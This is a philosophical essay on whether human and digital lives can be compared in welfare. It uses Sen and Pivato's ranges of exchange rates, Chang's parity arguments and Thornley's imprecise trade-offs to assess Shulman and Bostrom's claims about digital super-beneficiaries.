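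Chang considers a similar view, that two things can belong to such different spheres of value that no series of small improvements could make one better than the other, and no series of small losses could make it worse. She replies that such cases are hard to find, because we can usually compare a pitiful example of one sort of thing with a superb example of another. That seems right for a pitiful human life and a superb digital one. But the teacher's life isn't pitiful, so the reply doesn't show that any digital life could be better than hers.

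It is much easier to break the tie by making the digital life worse. If we replace more and more of the mind's discoveries with agony, its life eventually becomes worse than the teacher's. So somebody could consistently hold that any good life is better than any bad one, whoever lives them, but that no good digital life is better or worse than a good human one. This view allows only a very limited form of rough comparison, which covers the easy extreme cases but not differences in how good the good lives are.

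The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou considers replacing the small improvement with a huge one. If even a huge improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other, it is natural to conclude that the two are incomparable. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* allows that they might still be comparable as both positive, both negative or both fairly neutral. It also argues that there is room for other cases, in which an option combines a good feature with a bad one and is not positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall. In a talk on the same subject, Andreou suggested that if any options are incomparable, the interesting phenomenon is within at least one of them, not between them.

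Some digital lives might be like this. Imagine a mind that spends half its time in ecstasy beyond anything a human has felt and the other half in equally extreme agony. If nothing determines whether the ecstasy makes up for the agony, its life may not be good, bad or neutral overall, and we couldn't rank it against the teacher's, even though hers is plainly good. But a human life that combined such extremes would raise the same problem. On Andreou's suggestion, being digital doesn't by itself make a life incomparable, and two lives that are simply good can at least be compared as good lives.

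Incommensurability may also come in degrees. Hajek and Rabinowicz argue that it has a "fine structure", which can be illustrated with Rabinowicz's idea that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either. Perhaps the permissible preferences between the teacher's life and the digital one are evenly divided at first, and more of them favour the digital life as we add discoveries to it. If we can weigh discoveries against the goods in the teacher's life, adding enough of them may make every permissible preference favour the digital life, which is then better. If we can't, some permissible preferences will favour the teacher's life however many discoveries we add.

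## Partial comparison with a range of exchange rates

Pairs of good human and digital lives look hard to rank, although extreme pairs look easy. Economists have a method for such cases, which they developed for comparing people with one another. It uses a set of exchange rates between two subjects' welfare instead of a single rate, and a ranking counts only if it holds at every rate in the set.

### Sen's partial comparability

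In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) observed that two extreme positions had received all the attention. Some economists, like Alfred Marshall, treated different people's welfare as fully comparable, and others, like Lionel Robbins, treated it as not comparable at all. But many everyday judgements require some comparability, but not full comparability. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Emperor Nero. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans combined lost, though nobody could put his welfare and theirs on one exact scale.

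The formal version gives each person i a welfare scale u_i and a positive weight w_i, which converts points on that scale into a common unit. Moving from outcome y to outcome x then changes total welfare by

Σ w_i (u_i(x) − u_i(y)).

If we knew the weights, we could call x at least as good as y whenever this sum is zero or more. Sen allows a set of possible weights, and x counts as at least as good as y only if the sum is zero or more for all of them. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only the ratios between weights matter.

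Suppose Nero gains 100 points on his own scale from the fire, and 10,000 other Romans lose 10 points each on theirs. If the other Romans' points are all worth the same, their total loss is 100,000 points, and the fire is an improvement only if one of Nero's points is worth more than 1,000 of theirs. We can condemn the fire without knowing the exchange rate, as long as we can rule out rates that high.

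If we admit every combination of positive weights, x is better than y only when somebody gains and nobody loses, which was the rule for Ann and Ben. If we admit only one combination, every pair of outcomes has a ranking, as in classical utilitarianism. Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes. If x is at least as good as y on every weighting in a set, this also holds for every subset, so narrowing the set preserves these rankings and may add others.

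Sen thinks quite limited comparability is often enough for social decisions. Marcus Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, agrees, and gives examples such as moving wealth from the extremely rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague.

Pivato mainly aims to model the rough comparisons that Sen took as given. He describes each person by a mind and a set of circumstances, and ranks some of these pairs but not others. Comparison is easy when two minds are very similar or their circumstances are very different. He also argues that we already compare different minds. For example, a depressed woman considering antidepressants has to compare her own well-being with that of a slightly different person, since the drugs would change her moods and desires.

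The same approach works for gains, which can be compared without a common zero point for welfare. Pivato (2015), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of welfare gains*, assumes that we can sometimes say that one person gains more from one change than another person gains from a different change, and derives incomplete rankings that are roughly utilitarian.

The method is also useful for disagreements about things other than welfare. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) use a set of evaluation functions for cases such as climate policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

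### A human life at 80 and a digital life at d

Pivato considers only human minds, but one of his models suits human and digital lives well. In this model, every mind has the same zero point for well-being, perhaps nonexistence or permanent unconsciousness, but the units of well-being may differ between minds by some limited factor.

Suppose human lives have scores on one scale and digital lives on another, and zero on each scale is a life that is neither good nor bad for its subject. A particular human life scores 80, and a digital life scores d. Let r be the number of human units that one digital unit is worth, so the digital life is worth r × d human units. Suppose the facts about value determine only that r is at least 0.1 and at most 10.

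If d is positive, the digital life is worth most at r = 10 and least at r = 0.1. So it is worse than the human life at every admissible rate if d is below 8 (10d < 80), and better at every admissible rate if d is above 800 (0.1d > 80). If d is between 8 and 800, the digital life is better at some rates and worse at others, so neither life is better overall. They are not equally good either, since that would require r × d to be 80 at every rate, so they are incommensurable.

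| Digital life's score (d) | Worth in human units at r = 0.1 | Worth in human units at r = 10 | Compared with the human life at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.5 | −50 | Worse |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50 | Worse |
| 80 | 8 | 800 | Incommensurable |
| 81 | 8.1 | 810 | Incommensurable |
| 700 | 70 | 7,000 | Incommensurable |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | Better |

At exactly 8 or 800, one exchange rate makes the lives equal and all the others favour the same life. Versions of the model differ on whether that life counts as better, but nothing below depends on this.

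Raising d from 80 to 81 makes the digital life better than it was. At rates between about 0.988 and 1, it also makes the digital life better than the human one. But the human life is still better at lower rates, so the two lives are still incommensurable, as Raz's example of law and music led us to expect. d could even rise from 10 to 790, making the digital life 79 times as good, without changing how it compares with the human one.

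A narrower range makes more pairs comparable. If r is between 0.5 and 2, the digital life is worse below 40 and better above 160. In general, if the range runs from a to b, the thresholds are 80/b and 80/a.

The size of a digital unit is only a convention, so the fact that the range from 0.1 to 10 is centred on one for one does not make that rate fair. Multiplying every score on the digital scale by 1,000 would change the range to 0.0001 to 0.01 and the thresholds to 8,000 and 800,000. The highest rate would still be 100 times the lowest, and this ratio measures how rough the comparison is.

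In Pivato's model, the factor by which two minds' units may differ grows with the psychological distance between them, and doubling the distance squares the factor. If a factor of 10 in either direction is right for one digital mind, a mind twice as far from ours would have a factor of 100. Its life would be worse than the human's below 0.8 and better only above 8,000. St. Jules similarly holds that comparisons become vaguer as minds become less alike. However, nobody has a way of measuring the distance between a human mind and a digital one.

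### One rate, a range, every rate, or none

The size of the set of rates distinguishes four positions that a sceptic or an admirer of digital minds could hold:

- One rate: comparison is precise. If r is exactly 1, the digital life is worse below 80, equally good at 80 and better above it, and we can say by how much.
- A bounded range: comparison is rough. As in the example, some good digital lives are worse than the human life, some are better, and others are incommensurable with it.
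- Every positive rate: a good life of either kind is better than a bad life of the other. Two good lives are always incommensurable, and so are two bad ones, since some rate favours each.
- No rate at all: nothing converts one scale into the other. Even a good life and a bad one stand in no positive relation, so lives of the two kinds are incomparable.

The last position, incomparability, isn't just a more extreme version of the third. Widening the set of exchange rates removes rankings, but emptying it would make every ranking hold under the same rule, because a ranking holds unless it fails at some rate in the set. Somebody who believes in incomparability therefore has to say that the model doesn't apply.

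Pivato's model of human minds excludes the third position. One of his axioms is that, however well or badly off one person is, any other person would be at least as well off in some circumstances and no better off in some. This is hard to deny about two humans, but a sceptic about super-beneficiaries could deny it about a human and a digital mind.

A range can also be open at only one end. If r is at most 10 but can be arbitrarily close to zero, the digital life is worse than the human life below 8 and is never better. If r is at least 0.1 but has no maximum, the digital life is better above 800 and is worse only if it isn't good at all. So we need a minimum rate to argue that some digital life is better than a human one, and a maximum rate to argue that a good digital life is worse.

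The third position ranks good lives against bad ones only because the two scales share a zero. Pivato also considers the reverse case, where everyone's units are the same but their zeros may differ. If the zeros could differ by up to 30 units in either direction, a digital life scoring below 50 would be worse than the human life at 80, and one scoring above 110 would be better. But a human life at 10 and a digital life at −10 would be incommensurable. If the zeros could differ by any amount and every positive rate were admissible, no human life could be ranked against any digital life.

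A shared zero point for welfare seems easier to defend than any particular exchange rate. If neither a human nor a digital mind ever wakes up, it is hard to see how one could be better off than the other. A sceptic who thinks that each kind has its own standard of welfare will disagree, but on that view no choice of exchange rates would make their welfare comparable.

### Imprecise trade-offs within one life

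In the worked example, each life had a single score on its own scale, which assumes that we can add up everything good and bad in that life. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that we often can't do this precisely. Suppose a child must eat the last hundred peas on the plate to get jelly for dessert, and knows exactly how the peas and the jelly will taste. Eating the peas to get the jelly may be neither worth it nor not worth it, and this may still be true with one pea fewer.

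Thornley concludes that many exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise, and that this is why some lives are incommensurable. In the simplest hedonist version, a life has an amount of happiness h and an amount of suffering s, and its welfare is

r_h × h − r_s × s,

where the weights r_h and r_s are positive and add up to 1. Suppose that r_h may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Life A contains 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and life B contains 10 and 6. When r_h is 0.4, A scores 1 and B scores 0.4. When r_h is 0.6, A scores 2 and B scores 3.6. So A and B are incommensurable, and they would still be incommensurable if B had slightly more happiness.

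Thornley assumes that we can compare amounts of happiness, and amounts of suffering, between people. Even if we could also make these comparisons between a human and a digital mind, the human's life A and the digital mind's life B would still be incommensurable. But lives A and B would also be incommensurable if two humans lived them, so this is no special obstacle to comparing the lives of different kinds of minds.

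Objective list theorists can add further goods and bads, each with its own weight, including goods that only one kind of being can have. A human would score zero for the sense that no human possesses. The lives of the human and the digital mind could be incommensurable because nothing determines exactly how much that sense counts relative to friendship.

Imprecision in a life's score can add to imprecision in the exchange rate. Suppose the digital life scores anywhere from 600 to 1,000 on its own scale, depending on how we weigh its pleasures against its pains. At the lowest score and the lowest rate, it is worth 60 human units, so it isn't better than the human life at 80. A digital life that scored exactly 900 would be better.

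The single-score model is also wrong about eventful lives close to zero. It implies that a human life with a score of 0.8 is incommensurable only with digital lives between 0.08 and 8, and that a human life with a score of exactly zero is incommensurable with none. This seems right for a life in which almost nothing happens. But a life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering is neither good nor bad in Thornley's model, since it scores −1 when r_h is 0.4 and 2 when r_h is 0.6. It is also incommensurable with a plainly good life that contains 1 unit of happiness and no suffering.

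### Why an interval for each life is not enough

Representing each life's imprecise value as an interval loses information. In Thornley's model, a life with 9 units each of happiness and suffering scores between −1.8 and 1.8. If a hangnail adds 0.02 units of suffering, the life scores between −1.812 and 1.792. The two intervals overlap almost entirely, but the life without the hangnail is better because it scores higher at every admissible weighting.

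In her 2005 reply to Gert, Chang argued that intervals cannot represent parity either. Gert had proposed that one thing is better than another when its whole interval lies above the other's, and that things with overlapping intervals are neither better nor equally good. Chang refuted this rule in two ways. First, a thing and its exact twin have the same interval, so the rule implies that they are not equally good, which is absurd. Second, the rule excludes small improvements that leave neither of two things better. Take two things with overlapping intervals, and improve the one whose interval reaches at least as high. The improved version is better than the original only if its interval lies wholly above the original's, and then it also lies wholly above the other thing's. So the improved version is always better than the other thing.

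Chang then looks for a better rule. Two intervals can be positioned in only seven ways, not counting swaps, so one can check every rule that assigns a value relation to each position. She assumes that an interval wholly above another represents something better, that only identical intervals represent equality, and that turning the picture upside down turns "better" into "worse". She also assumes that "better than" is transitive, that parity is symmetric, that the four relations exclude one another, and that we can improve either of two things on a par without making it better than the other.

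These assumptions reduce the possible rules to forty-six, then four, then one. Under the remaining rule, one thing is better than another if neither end of its interval is lower than the corresponding end of the other's and at least one end is higher. Two things are on a par if one interval extends beyond the other at both ends.

This rule has the consequence, which Chang rejects, that among any three things on a par there are two such that anything better than both is also better than the third. Suppose the three have the intervals 1 to 9, 2 to 8, and 4 to 6. Anything better than both the widest and the narrowest must have a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 4, so it is also better than the one with the interval 2 to 8.

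But suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange could be better than either alone but not better than pineapple, which tastes quite different. Similarly, a mixture of apple and pineapple could be better than either but not better than orange, and a mixture of orange and pineapple could be better than either but not better than apple. The surviving rule implies that these three claims can't all be true together.

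The proof rules out every interval rule but one. The case against the remaining rule depends on the juice example, and someone who was sure that intervals were right could deny that all three mixtures are possible. It would be strange to be sure that they aren't, though, because whether apple goes well with orange has little to do with pineapple.

Chang's result doesn't undermine the worked example. In human units, the human life is the single point 80 and the digital life at d = 80 is the interval from 8 to 800, which extends beyond 80 at both ends, so the example follows the surviving rule. The awkward pattern needs three things that are all on a par, but any three lives here include two of the same kind, which can be ranked on their own scale.

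Sets of weights can also represent the juices. Suppose three goods have weights that add up to 1, each between 0.1 and 0.8, and three lives each contain one unit of a different good. A life with a unit each of the first two goods is better than a life with only one of them. But it is not better than the life with the third good, because when the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it scores 0.2 and the third life scores 0.8. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two combinations. We should therefore keep track of the rates themselves and check whether a ranking holds at all of them, instead of giving each life an interval.

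Using a range of exchange rates doesn't show that incommensurable lives are on a par. At any single rate, one life is better or the two are equally good, and the model represents incommensurability as disagreement between these rankings. Someone who thinks "better" is vague can treat each rate as one way of making the word precise, and someone who thinks there is a true rate can treat the range as our uncertainty about it.

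Pivato compares two of these readings to two theories in physics. In classical physics, one of two distant events may have happened first even if our clocks are too inaccurate to tell which. In special relativity, for some pairs of events, neither happened first. He leaves open which reading is right for welfare, and the same mathematics works for both.

The model also contains nothing like the evaluative difference that Chang uses to explain parity, and it can't distinguish parity from incomparability when d is between 8 and 800. Chang's principle about small changes would favour parity in that range. When d is 7, the digital life is worse than the human's, so the two are comparable, and raising d to 9 is a small change in a single respect. But the objections to that principle apply here too.

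### Where the ends of the range come from

The range in the example was arbitrary, and every ranking depends on it. We could get a range from comparisons we already feel sure about. Suppose that a day of disabling pain lowers a digital mind's score by 20 points on its own scale. Suppose we are also sure that this is worse for the mind than a day with a mild headache is for a human, which lowers the human's score by 2 units, but not as bad as a day of torture, which lowers it by 200. Then 20r is between 2 and 200, so r is between 0.1 and 10.

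We could then use two judgements about pain to rank whole lives that we had no confident opinion about. But this requires one exchange rate to apply to everything on the digital scale. If a digital mind's pleasures convert at a different rate from its pains, judgements about pain can't limit the rate for a life full of pleasure.

Some comparisons that look safe are inconsistent. Pivato describes a proof by Pattanaik and Xu that the rule "a subject with more of every good thing than another is better off" fails if individuals differ even slightly in what they prefer.

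Let (1, 2) stand for 1 unit of knowledge and 2 of company. Suppose that a human is better off with (1, 2) than with (2, 1), that the reverse is true of a digital mind, and that a trace more of each good doesn't change either ranking. By the rule that a subject with more of every good is better off, the human with (2.01, 1.01) is better off than the digital mind with (2, 1). The human is better off still with (1, 2). By the rule again, the digital mind with (1.01, 2.01) is better off than the human with (1, 2). But the digital mind is better off with (2, 1) than with (1.01, 2.01), so the digital mind with (2, 1) is better off than itself. To avoid this, we would have to apply the rule only when one subject has a good deal more of everything, and we would then need to know how much more is enough.

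Pivato also suggests using a jury. Each juror ranks every combination of mind and circumstances, and we accept only the rankings that all the jurors share. If the jurors' exchange rates for digital welfare run from 0.1 to 10, that is the range we use. But requiring unanimity gives extreme jurors a lot of power. A single juror who valued a digital unit at a millionth of a human one would raise the upper threshold from 800 to 80 million, and we couldn't exclude that juror without already having a view on which rates are reasonable.

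Requiring only a two-thirds majority creates a different problem, because the majority's rankings can form a cycle. Suppose three jurors compare three lives of different kinds. One juror ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two of the three think A is better than B, two think B is better than C, and two think C is better than A.

Measurements could replace the jurors. Pivato imagines a "hedometer" that measures anybody's welfare in standard units. No such instrument exists, but we could collect several candidate measures, based for example on hormone levels and physical health, and accept the rankings on which they all agree. Digital minds have no hormones, and the candidates that might apply to them disagree enormously. In the commenter's example about numbers of neurons, the highest estimate of the animal's welfare was a billion times the lowest.

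There may also be pairs of subjects for whom no range of exchange rates is right. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) tries to justify comparing units of utility between people, and finds that only some combinations of people's utilities are comparable. If that is true of humans, we can't assume that there is even a rough exchange rate between every human and every digital mind.

On Rabinowicz's account, the range would end where preferring one of the lives stopped being permissible. But none of these methods seems likely to produce an exact number, and the model needs one. If the range starts at exactly 0.1, a digital life that scores 799 is incommensurable with the human life, and one that scores 801 is better. It may seem hard to believe that such a small difference could matter.

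A precise exchange rate has a more abrupt boundary, though. If r is exactly 1, raising d from 79 to 81 changes the digital life from worse than the human life to better. If r ranges from 0.1 to 10, no such small change can do that, because the two lives are incommensurable over a wide interval of d in between.

Thornley's model has a similar feature. A life with 9 units of happiness and 5.99 of suffering is good at every admissible weighting. Adding a hangnail, at 0.02 units of suffering, means the life is no longer good at every weighting, but it would take more than 13.5 units of suffering to make it bad. A hangnail can turn a good life into a bad one only if the life is nearly empty, such as one that otherwise contains only 0.01 units of happiness. That seems reasonable, since the hangnail would be most of what happened in that life.

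We could also treat the ends of the range as vague. Sen mentions that the study of inexact comparisons can be extended to "fuzzy" ones. Suppose the lowest admissible rate is somewhere between 0.08 and 0.12, with no fact about exactly where. Then the digital life is definitely better than the human life above 1,000 and definitely not better below about 667. In between, it is indeterminate whether the digital life is better.

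Broome's collapsing principle eliminates the borderline cases here. Between 667 and 1,000, it is false that the human life is better and not false that the digital life is better, so the principle implies that the digital life is better, and the boundary is sharp again. Someone who believes in a range has to accept sharp ends, reject Broome's principle, or attribute the whole range to vagueness and say that no lives are definitely incommensurable. Rejecting the principle seems reasonable, given the counterexample of the statue and its crown. But 0.08 and 0.12 are exact numbers too, and it is no easier to explain why the vagueness should start and stop there.

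It is hard to believe that the range has sharp ends as a matter of fact about value, because nothing in our judgements about headaches and torture could explain why a rate of 10 is admissible and a rate of 10.01 is not. Sharp ends are easier to accept as a simplification, if we rely only on rankings that would stay the same if the ends moved a little. A digital life that scores 5,000 is better than the human life at 80 whether the lowest rate is 0.08 or 0.12. A digital life that scores 810 is better if the lowest rate is 0.1 but not if it is 0.08, so we shouldn't put much weight on that ranking.

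## What rough comparison shows about super-beneficiaries

If a range of exchange rates is the best we can do, some claims about digital minds may hold at every rate in it and others may not. Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of super-beneficiaries contains at least four claims:

- Level: some digital life could be far better for its subject than any human life.
- Efficiency: a digital mind could gain more welfare than a human from the same resources.
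- Entitlement: because they would gain more, digital minds would have a stronger claim to resources.
- Numbers: digital minds could together have more welfare than humans because there would be so many of them.

Only the efficiency claim matches the definition of a super-beneficiary, which doesn't depend on how good the being's life is or how many such beings there are. Billions of digital minds could have more total welfare than humanity even if each enjoyed life less than we do and took more resources to run.

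People often make several of these claims at once. The forum post *digital minds are most of what matters*, for example, argues both that nearly all future beings may be digital and that their average welfare may be vastly higher than ours. We could check the first claim by counting, but to check the second we would need some way to compare their welfare with ours.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse claims about individuals with claims about populations. The ease of copying software doesn't make digital minds efficient, either individually or as a group, just as a country can grow more wheat than its neighbour while getting less from each field. However, the abstract of Shulman and Bostrom's paper does present the collective benefits of mass-produced minds as an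 alternative to individuals with a superhuman ability to benefit, and the commentary allows that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong section. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, treats the population explosion and the welfare ranges of individual minds as separate topics.

Copying helps with efficiency in one way. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a baby takes nine months to produce, whereas a copied mind is mature from the start. With a fixed budget for creating new lives, we would save the cost of raising each digital mind to adulthood. But childhood is part of a human life, and often a good part, so the money spent on it isn't just overhead.

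### Routes that need only minds like ours

Besides copying, three of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes to super-beneficiary status (cost of living, speed and hedonic skew) could work even if digital minds were almost exactly like human ones. Anyone who accepts comparisons between a woman and a digital copy of her can assess these routes without comparing beings of different kinds.

The simplest way for a digital mind to be a super-beneficiary is to have a lower cost of living. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a human-like mind to become far cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. A digital mind doesn't need a heated house or a car, and it doesn't fall ill or grow old. If a month of its life is as good as a month of a human's and costs a tenth as much, it uses resources ten times as efficiently. But the lower cost is an empirical claim, and the commentary observes that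 Shulman and Bostrom call it plausible without citing a source, and offer little argument beyond the likely fall in hardware prices.

Digital minds could also run faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind with human-like abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They argue that extra life should be measured by the time its subject experiences. On this measure, a mind that experiences a thousand years in one calendar year has gained a thousand years of life.

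Speed costs money, however. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware, up to speeds much faster than a human's. If so, speed doesn't make a year of experience much cheaper, but it lets one individual have more of them. A billionaire can't buy more than one year of experience per calendar year, but a digital mind with a thousand times the usual budget could have nearly a thousand. Resources that would have supported a thousand digital minds could then all benefit one, so the cost advantage of digital minds could go to an individual rather than a population.

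Hedonic skew means spending more time in the better parts of the range of feelings that humans already have. Our appetite limits how much we can enjoy food, and the pleasure of high status is scarce because not everyone can rank above everyone else. Suppose a woman's waking day contains six pleasant hours, two unpleasant ones and eight neutral ones. If each pleasant hour counts as 1 and each unpleasant hour as −1, her day scores 4. A digital counterpart with sixteen pleasant hours of the same intensity would score 16, four times as much. We don't need an exchange rate between human and digital pleasures to compare the two days, because the digital mind feels nothing that the woman doesn't also feel.

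Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the technology needed to build such minds would probably also let us improve human moods. They think this would be harder and riskier in a human, because it might require brain surgery or elaborate drug treatment, and because a drastic change might destroy the person's identity. Still, the fair comparison is with a human whose moods we have improved as far as we reasonably can, which would make the digital mind's advantage in the example less than fourfold.

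For a hedonist, speed and skew could also support the level claim. A digital mind with a thousand years of experience, all as pleasant as those sixteen-hour days, would have 50 times the net pleasure of a woman who lived for eighty years at 4 points a day. If it ran a million times faster than a human for eighty calendar years, it would have four million times as much. Parfit found such a life hard to imagine, but on simple hedonism an ordinary pleasant life would reach that total if it were long enough.

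One can resist this in at least two ways. Someone who thinks the best lives contain a variety of goods may doubt that the eighty-millionth year adds as much as the eightieth. Someone else may doubt that a mind is still living the same life after eighty million years if it has forgotten its early years and cares about none of the same things. The total might then belong to a long series of subjects, in which case it would support the numbers claim instead. Both doubts would apply equally to a human who lived that long, so neither depends on comparing different kinds of being.

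### Routes that need a measure across kinds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that digital minds could feel bliss that no human brain can produce, a route they call hedonic range. We would need a common scale to say how many times better this bliss is than the best human pleasure, but a ranking might be enough for the efficiency claim. If an hour of digital bliss is at least as good as an hour of the best human pleasure and takes fewer resources, the digital mind gets more from its resources, however much better the bliss is.

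On desire theories, digital minds might become super-beneficiaries by having preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind that wants only to have a particular red button pressed at least once. Some desire theories would exclude this wish as unreasonable, like the wish of someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count only desires that the subject endorses or that come with suitable feelings. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could give digital minds ordinary human desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and provide close equivalents in virtual reality.

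Comparing a human with a digital mind that wants human things only requires comparing similar minds, at least if virtual love is as good as real love. A digital mind that wants only for someone to press a button is harder to compare with a human. If we measure welfare by the share of a subject's desires that are satisfied, this mind reaches 100 per cent as soon as someone presses the button, which no human ever does. If we count satisfied desires, it has one and the average human has thousands. Both measures are compatible with the idea that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so that idea doesn't determine whether the button mind is a super-beneficiary.

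The route through preference strength depends even more on a common measure. One could give every agent equal say, but that rules out most super-beneficiaries of this sort in advance, because nobody's preferences can have much more weight than anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom also object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. One could instead weight agents by what they could get in a bargain, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. The commentary points out that the discussion contains little argument that digital minds would have stronger preferences than ours. This route seems the weakest of the nine.

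Objective list theories offer more grounds for comparison, because many of the goods on their lists seem open to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that know more than any human could, have never done anything wrong, and carry out projects far more elaborate than ours without losing motivation. They also suggest that friendship can be broken down into parts, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and that a digital mind could have more and closer friendships that last much longer. If a digital mind had much more of every good than a human, it would be natural to call its life better, but saying how much better would require weights for the goods.

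Shulman and Bostrom have the most trouble with the view that welfare is flourishing. On an Aristotelian version, a being flourishes to the extent that it realises its nature. They think digital minds could match human flourishing and probably go somewhat beyond it, but they admit that it "is less clear" how to understand radically superhuman flourishing. This admission is significant because flourishing is the theory of welfare that gives the sceptic the most support. The argument that each kind has its own standard relies on a view of this sort.

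The last route is mind scale. Suppose that a mind's welfare is proportional to its running cost raised to some power p. If p is one half, a mind that costs 100 times as much has only 10 times the welfare, so 100 small minds would have more welfare for the same money. If p is 2, the expensive mind has 10,000 times the welfare, so we should build very large minds. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, though less surprising if the concept of well-being is itself anchored in human nature. But to find p, we would have to compare the welfare of minds as different as an insect and a superintelligence.

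A more modest version avoids this difficulty. Large parts of the human brain process fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people. A digital mind without these parts might therefore be as aware as we are and take less computing power to run, and we could compare it with a blind human.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that their conclusion is more robust because only one of their nine routes to super-beneficiaries has to work. This would be more convincing if the routes were independent, but all nine fail if digital minds have no welfare. If nothing makes welfare comparable across kinds of mind, hedonic range, preference strength and the more exotic versions of the others fail together. The case for super-beneficiaries therefore depends mostly on digital minds like ours, and especially on how cheap they would be to run.

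### The survival condition

A cheap enough mind could be a super-beneficiary even if we knew its exchange rate only roughly. Suppose that some amount of resources gives a human 1 unit of welfare and gives a digital mind m units on its own scale. At an exchange rate of r, the digital mind's gain is worth r × m human units. The claim that the digital mind gains more is true at every admissible rate if it is true at the lowest one, so the condition is:

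m × (lowest admissible rate) > 1.

Let m be the digital being's gain divided by the human's. The digital being gains more if m times the lowest admissible rate is above 1, and the human gains more if m times the highest admissible rate is below 1. Otherwise, apart from the boundary cases, neither gain is greater. The same test works for whole lives. The digital life that scored 1,000 was better than the human life at 80 because m was 1,000/80, or 12.5, and 12.5 times the lowest rate of 0.1 is 1.25.

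Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 digital months for one human month. Let r now be the value of a typical digital month in typical human months. The digital minds gain more than the human if every admissible value of r is above 1/120, or about 0.0083. If r can be anything from 0.1 to 10, they gain between 12 and 1,200 times as much. If r can be anything from 0.001 to 10, they gain between 0.12 and 1,200 times as much, so the comparison is undetermined.

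The calculation depends on several assumptions, most importantly that digital minds have welfare and that their months are worth living, since 120 months of misery would be worse than none. The figures are hypothetical and include the cost of energy but not hardware.

The 120 months are also spread across ten minds, so they don't show how much any one mind could gain. We could instead give all the energy to one mind and run it for ten years, or perhaps ten times faster for one year. That mind would gain as much as the ten together only if its tenth year were worth as much to it as a first year would be to another mind.

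The comparison also depends on what the human would lose. If she is already comfortable and the energy would only heat her swimming pool, she gains much less from it than a month of life, and the digital advantage is greater than 120 at a rate of 1. If she dies in a temporary shortage for lack of a month's energy, she might lose forty years, or 480 months. A digital mind that stopped for lack of power might lose nothing if someone could store it and restart it later. If the ten minds would otherwise never run, they would gain 120 months, which is only a quarter of her loss at a rate of 1. The lowest admissible rate would have to be above 4 for them to gain more than she loses.

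A lowest rate of 0.1 seems cautious for a digital copy of a human, since it is hard to see why the copy's good month would be worth less than a tenth of the original's. For an alien mind, we may have no reason to exclude 0.001 or even lower rates. So the efficiency claim is fairly secure for digital minds like ours that take few resources to run, if any such minds have welfare, and much less secure for the minds that Shulman and Bostrom find most exciting.

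Even if there is a true rate, averaging over its possible values doesn't help settle the undetermined cases unless we have some reason to prefer one unit. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.001 or 10. Its average is about 5, so the 120 digital months are worth about 600 human months on average, and the digital minds seem to gain far more. If we measure in digital months instead, the human month is worth either 1,000 digital months or 0.1, which averages to about 500. On the same evidence, the human now seems to gain about four times as much as the digital minds.

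### What experts expect

*Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, that included a question about super-beneficiaries. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040 and imagine the world ten years after its creation. They then estimated what proportion of all digital welfare would come from minds that each had a greater welfare capacity than 1,000 humans.

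The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. Most of the sceptics' reasons concerned what people would build within ten years. They doubted the technology would be ready, and thought companies would prefer many small, cheap systems to a few enormous ones. Some also suspected that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, so that a mind with 1,000 times the hardware might only be better at telling similar states apart. Others doubted that "1,000 times" means anything when applied to welfare.

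Respondents on the other side saw no obvious upper limit on digital welfare, and some predicted that utilitarians would deliberately create super-beneficiaries. They also pointed out that a mind on faster hardware could accumulate far more welfare than a human even if its experiences were no more intense than ours, which is a comparison between similar minds. Another argument was that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. That would be some evidence that minds can differ enormously in their capacity for welfare, but anyone who doubts that we can compare humans with digital minds will probably also doubt that we can compare humans with insects.

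We can't tell from the median how likely respondents thought super-beneficiaries were. Some argued that such minds would account for either almost none of the total or almost all of it. Caviola and Saad's instructions encouraged people to answer for their median scenario, the one in the middle of the outcomes they considered plausible. Someone who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that super-beneficiaries would dominate and a 60 per cent chance that there would be none could therefore have answered zero. Since every question was optional, people who thought this one was meaningless may have skipped it.

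Caviola and Saad planned to run the survey every year, but no later edition seems to have appeared. The closest thing to a newer forecast is *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. It counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, without addressing how much welfare they have. Even counting them is difficult, because one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends.

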